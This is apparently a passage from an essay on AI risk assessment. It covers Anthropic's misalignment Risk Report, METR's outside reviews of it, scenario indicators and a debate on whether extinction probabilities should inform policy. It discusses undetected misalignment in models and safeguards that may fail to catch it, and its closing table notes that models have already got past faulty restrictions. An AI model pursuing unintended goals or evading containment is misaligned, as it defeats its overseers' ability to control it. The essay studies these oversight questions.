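Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, worded as "unlikely" or "low" where a PRA would give numbers. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the chance is 4%. The vague wording of the 1976 swine flu memos caused the same problem.

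Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three members of METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their correction is useful even though it leaves the conclusion unchanged, because a safety argument that rests on limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model.

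The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR saw far more internal data for its November assessment of research at Anthropic, but Anthropic's redactions mean readers have to take much of the result on trust. The company said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers.

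METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models and to its overall rate of progress, so the review may not have prompted the decision.

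Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges adds that the law would not let an accountant audit a company with which they had ties as close as METR's to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

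The comparison with the Lewis Committee supports part of this criticism, because a regulator acted on the committee's findings, while METR can only persuade. But METR's published disagreements show that a reviewer without formal power can still find weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that several competitors will give the same reviewer access.

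### Attaching indicators to scenarios

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners first write several contrasting futures. They then look for nearer events that would be more likely in one future than in another, and ask forecasters how likely each event is. Planners learn which future is becoming more likely by seeing which of these events happen, and the forecasts can give them some earlier warning.

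An indicator is more useful the more its probability differs between the possible futures. Even a striking event is uninformative if it is equally likely in all of them. Suppose a planner gives a 20% chance to a future in which AI soon automates AI research, and an indicator has a 60% chance of appearing within a year in that future and a 20% chance otherwise. The planner should raise the 20% estimate to 43% if the indicator appears within the year and lower it to 11% if it does not.

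Grading near-term predictions works better for AI capabilities than for AI catastrophe. Many of the predictions in *AI 2027* have already been graded, but the worried and sceptical forecasters who met in 2023 found no near-term question whose answer would do much to settle their dispute.

Murray and colleagues use test scores as indicators in a similar way, but the virology results showed that a high score doesn't necessarily mean much practical help for a beginner. Trials with people are slower and more expensive, but they measure a step much closer to the harm. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to check individual parts of a risk model, since nobody can check the whole model.

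European rules already encourage developers to combine the two methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to both model and estimate systemic risks. Murray and colleagues list these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify. Developers therefore have much freedom to choose the scenarios and assumptions that determine the result.

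### Should the probabilities inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable theory, or relying on judgement. No past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves judgement, and they call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a government owes people a better explanation when it restricts their freedom.

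Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record cannot justify trusting these forecasts. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

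This result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Asking only about rare events can reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only a 5% chance that none will happen, so seeing none would be evidence of exaggeration. The test can't show whether skill at judging rare coups or earthquakes carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about finding comparable events still apply there.

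They add that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that specialists forecast less well. Results on the tournament's resolved questions do not support this.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only reasons the estimates might be too high, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible political position, but it does not follow from the estimates being unreliable.

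Another reader pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but AI forecasters have no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable in any case. Forecasters could partly solve this by following the example of the climate scenarios and estimating the risk separately under each of several specified policies.

An unreliable estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. The tournament's two groups gave median probabilities of 0.38% and 3% for extinction by AI before 2100. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, both groups should support it. If the threshold is 1%, they should disagree, and the government has to decide whom to believe. Both medians may be far too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor would argue, so the argument is strongest for measures cheap enough to be justified by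 a very small risk.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that policymakers express uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability. This would avoid false precision, but officials who must choose between two expensive measures will still need some idea of which danger is more likely.

### How far each practice transfers

| Practice | What it did in earlier cases | Does it transfer to AI? |
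|---|---|---|
| Counting past catastrophes | Showed that reactor cores melt more often than most assessments had predicted | Not at all, since none has happened |
| Combining component failure rates | Let analysts check the lowest level of a fault tree | Not at all for the model itself |
| Measuring the hazard directly | Removed most of the estimated danger from large asteroids | Not at all, since future models do not yet exist |
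| Splitting the risk into stages | Drew attention to small leaks and human error in reactors | Partly: it locates disagreements, but the product is unreliable |
| Mapping pathways | Found an explosion risk at a weapons incinerator, but missed the largest earthquakes off Fukushima | Partly: nobody can show that the list is complete |
| Counting precursors | Gave a much higher rate of core damage than the Reactor Safety Study | Partly: it needs compulsory reports and a sound denominator |
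| Containment that does not depend on foreseeing the accident | Protected the public at Three Mile Island | Partly: developers can restrict access, but models have already got past faulty restrictions |
| Attaching indicators to scenarios | Little record as a combined method, though dated scenarios such as "Next Wave" were easier to check | Partly: it works for capabilities, much less for catastrophe |
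| Having several teams assess one system | Exposed differences of up to 25,000-fold at an ammonia plant | Fully |
| Outside review | Found that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its uncertainty | Fully, if reviewers have access and can publish |
| Exercises | Revealed gaps in quarantine and testing plans that officials then left open | Fully, because they test people and institutions |
| Stating ranges and assumptions | Let later readers see which claims had failed | Fully |
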